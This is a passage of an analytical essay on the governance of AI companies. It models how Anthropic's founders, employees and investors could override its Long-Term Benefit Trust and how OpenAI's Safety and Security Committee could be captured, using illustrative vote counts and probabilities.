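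Employees who are not co-founders receive another special class of shares, Class E, which has no economic rights. Anthropic says these shares vote "only on certain limited matters". Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employees to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI reads the filing as giving employees a vote on specified protections. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

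These descriptions are compatible if the founders need the employees' agreement to take away the Trust's powers. Class E would then be both a check on the founders and the last thing they need for an override. Anthropic summarizes the share classes on the cover of the registration statement but does not state there what majority such a vote would require.

The biggest change is whose override the trustees have to fear. Fried and Reiter's case for an override was that it would make the trustees more careful with investors' money. If an override now needs a majority of the general vote, outside investors can't pass one on their own, because all the Class A shares together have only 49.9%. The founders can block an override, and they can pass one with the employees' help. The founders include the company's two most senior managers, whose decisions the Trust exists to check.

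### Counting the votes in one attempt

Suppose the Trust's directors stop a profitable launch, and some of the founders respond by trying to end the Trust's powers. Assume that their motion needs more than half of the general vote and more than half of all Class E votes, and that 5,000 employees have one vote each.

Four founders support the motion and three oppose it. All of the Class F share's votes go to the majority, so the motion has 50.1% of the general vote. It passes that test even if every other stockholder votes against it, including the three dissenting founders voting their own Class A shares.

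The employees then vote, and the motion needs 2,501 yes votes to pass. If 4,000 employees take part and 60% say yes, it gets 2,400 votes and fails by 101. If the rule counted only the votes cast, the same result would end the Trust's powers.

If three founders support the motion, three oppose it and one abstains, neither side has the four votes it needs. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 45% of the Class A votes favor the motion, it gets 45% of the total and fails. The public's votes therefore matter most when the founders disagree.

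A higher threshold would make the public matter more often. The table shows how much support the founders would need from the Class A shares if at least four of them agreed.

| Share of the general vote required | Share of Class A votes needed |
|---|---|
| More than half | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The seven founders would supply part of the required vote themselves. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they hold, by a rough estimate, 15% of the Class A votes. Even under the two-thirds rule, they would need to persuade a fair number of outsiders, though that might be easy if the Trust had just blocked a profitable product.

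Employees may be harder to predict. Many joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety and might defend the Trust, but they also work for the founders and often own stock. At OpenAI in 2023, about 91% of the staff signed a letter demanding their chief executive's return. If Anthropic's staff sided as firmly with their own chief executive, the employee vote would not protect the Trust.

The assumed rule leaves out the Trust's own class vote, which the Trust could normally use to block a charter amendment that cut its powers. An override can work without the Trust's consent only if the governing documents already include it.

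The Trust might lose its board majority even without a stockholder vote. One of its four board seats needs an additional approval, and whoever gives that approval could withhold it, leaving the Trust with three of the seven directors.

### What ends the founders' control

Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Founders can lose their place by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Ya Libnan adds that a transition period follows, and that the count includes founders' successors, so the arrangement might outlast the original seven.

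Without successors, the founders' control would end once five of the seven had left. If each had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance of this happening would be about 10% within ten years and about 51% within twenty. The seven have stayed together for more than five years, so 5% may be too high. But they are also friends and relatives, and a serious quarrel could make several leave at once.

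*The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (Adams, 2026) found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at companies with two classes of stock than at companies with one. But Anthropic's founders can keep their special voting rights without keeping the top job, as long as they remain at the company in some role and hold enough shares.

The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust will still elect most of the board after the founders' share expires, and no other holder will have a built-in majority of the general vote. Investors could then exert more pressure. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a new owner could assemble a large block of votes. That owner could win the three seats the Trust doesn't control and perhaps take part in whatever override remained.

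### The same test for OpenAI's Committee

OpenAI's stockholders have no comparable override, since they can't remove the members of the Safety and Security Committee or end its powers. The Committee's authority also rests on commitments to two attorneys general, so capture would have to come from the inside.

The most obvious weakness is overlapping membership. Nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on the board of the operating company, including Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, three of the Committee's five known members. These three may approve a budget that depends on a new model in one meeting and judge the model's safety in another. The rule against considering stockholders' interests applies to the second meeting, but they would still know that the budget depends on the model.

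In the earlier example, each of five members objected to a dangerous launch with probability 0.8, and a majority stopped it 94% of the time. If the three who also sit on the company's board each objected with probability 0.4, the figure would drop to 62%. If those three never objected, the other two could not stop a launch.

The overlap also helps the Committee, because company directors learn about products early and can question managers throughout the year. A Committee made up entirely of outsiders might know nothing about a model until the final briefing. OpenAI could get much of the same benefit from members who attend the company's board meetings without a vote, as Zico Kolter does.

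Managers can also influence the Committee through the evidence, because they run the tests, write the reports and choose the launch date. Even if it hides nothing, a team that believes in its model will describe a borderline result more favorably than a skeptic would, and a committee without its own staff has no other account to compare it with.

Committee members face this pressure at every launch, because after asking for a delay they still have to work with the same managers on the next model. They may object less often to preserve goodwill. Kolter testified that there had been no pushback against the Committee's requests. That is reassuring if the requests were demanding, but less so if members had learned to ask only for what managers would accept.

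### Whether appointment power resists capture better

Supporters of appointment power can argue that it gives outsiders fewer occasions to apply pressure. The Trust has elected a director about once every eight months, and nobody knows in advance which launches a new director will vote on. Lobbying a trustee about an appointment next spring therefore doesn't help a manager who has a deadline next week.

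Suppose, for illustration, that a committee reviews ten launches a year and has a 5% chance of giving in to pressure on each one. It will give in at least once in 40% of years, and on an average of 0.5 launches a year. Trustees who fill one seat a year, with the same chance of giving in, will choose a compromised director in only 5% of years.

But that director might stay for three years and vote on 30 launches. Each year's appointment then puts an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 launches in front of a compromised director, three times the committee's figure. The two arrangements carry equal risk if the director's vote decides the outcome a third of the time. On Anthropic's board, it could be decisive more often, because all four of the Trust's directors must agree to stop a launch that the other three support.

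The trustees can correct the mistake if they notice it. Removing the director after one year instead of three would cut the 1.5 launches to 0.5, the same as for the committee. But they may not notice, because a compromised director can give respectable reasons for every vote, and a launch can go ahead without a board vote.

The directors the trustees choose also face pressure. Suppose every director and committee member wants to stop a dangerous model, but each has a 5% chance of giving in. The four Trust-elected directors all have to hold firm, so the attempt to stop the model fails about 19% of the time. A five-person committee that decides by majority fails only if at least three members give in, which happens about 0.1% of the time if their decisions are independent. In practice the same argument or threat would reach all five, so the real figure would be higher. The Trust's distance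 from the launch protects the trustees from this pressure, but the decision still depends on directors who meet the chief executive regularly and have a legal duty to consider profits.

The Trust would resist capture better if it needed a smaller share of its directors to stop a launch. If it chose five of the seven directors, and each still had a 5% chance of giving way, four firm directors would be enough, and an attempt to stop a launch would fail only about 2% of the time.

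Appointment power protects least against the influence of the trustees' own social circle. Trustees tend to choose people whose judgment they respect, who often think as they do. If the trustees underestimate some kind of danger, they may elect four directors who underestimate it too, then choose successors for themselves who do the same. This can happen without anyone pressuring them, and each new appointment will look sensible to the others.
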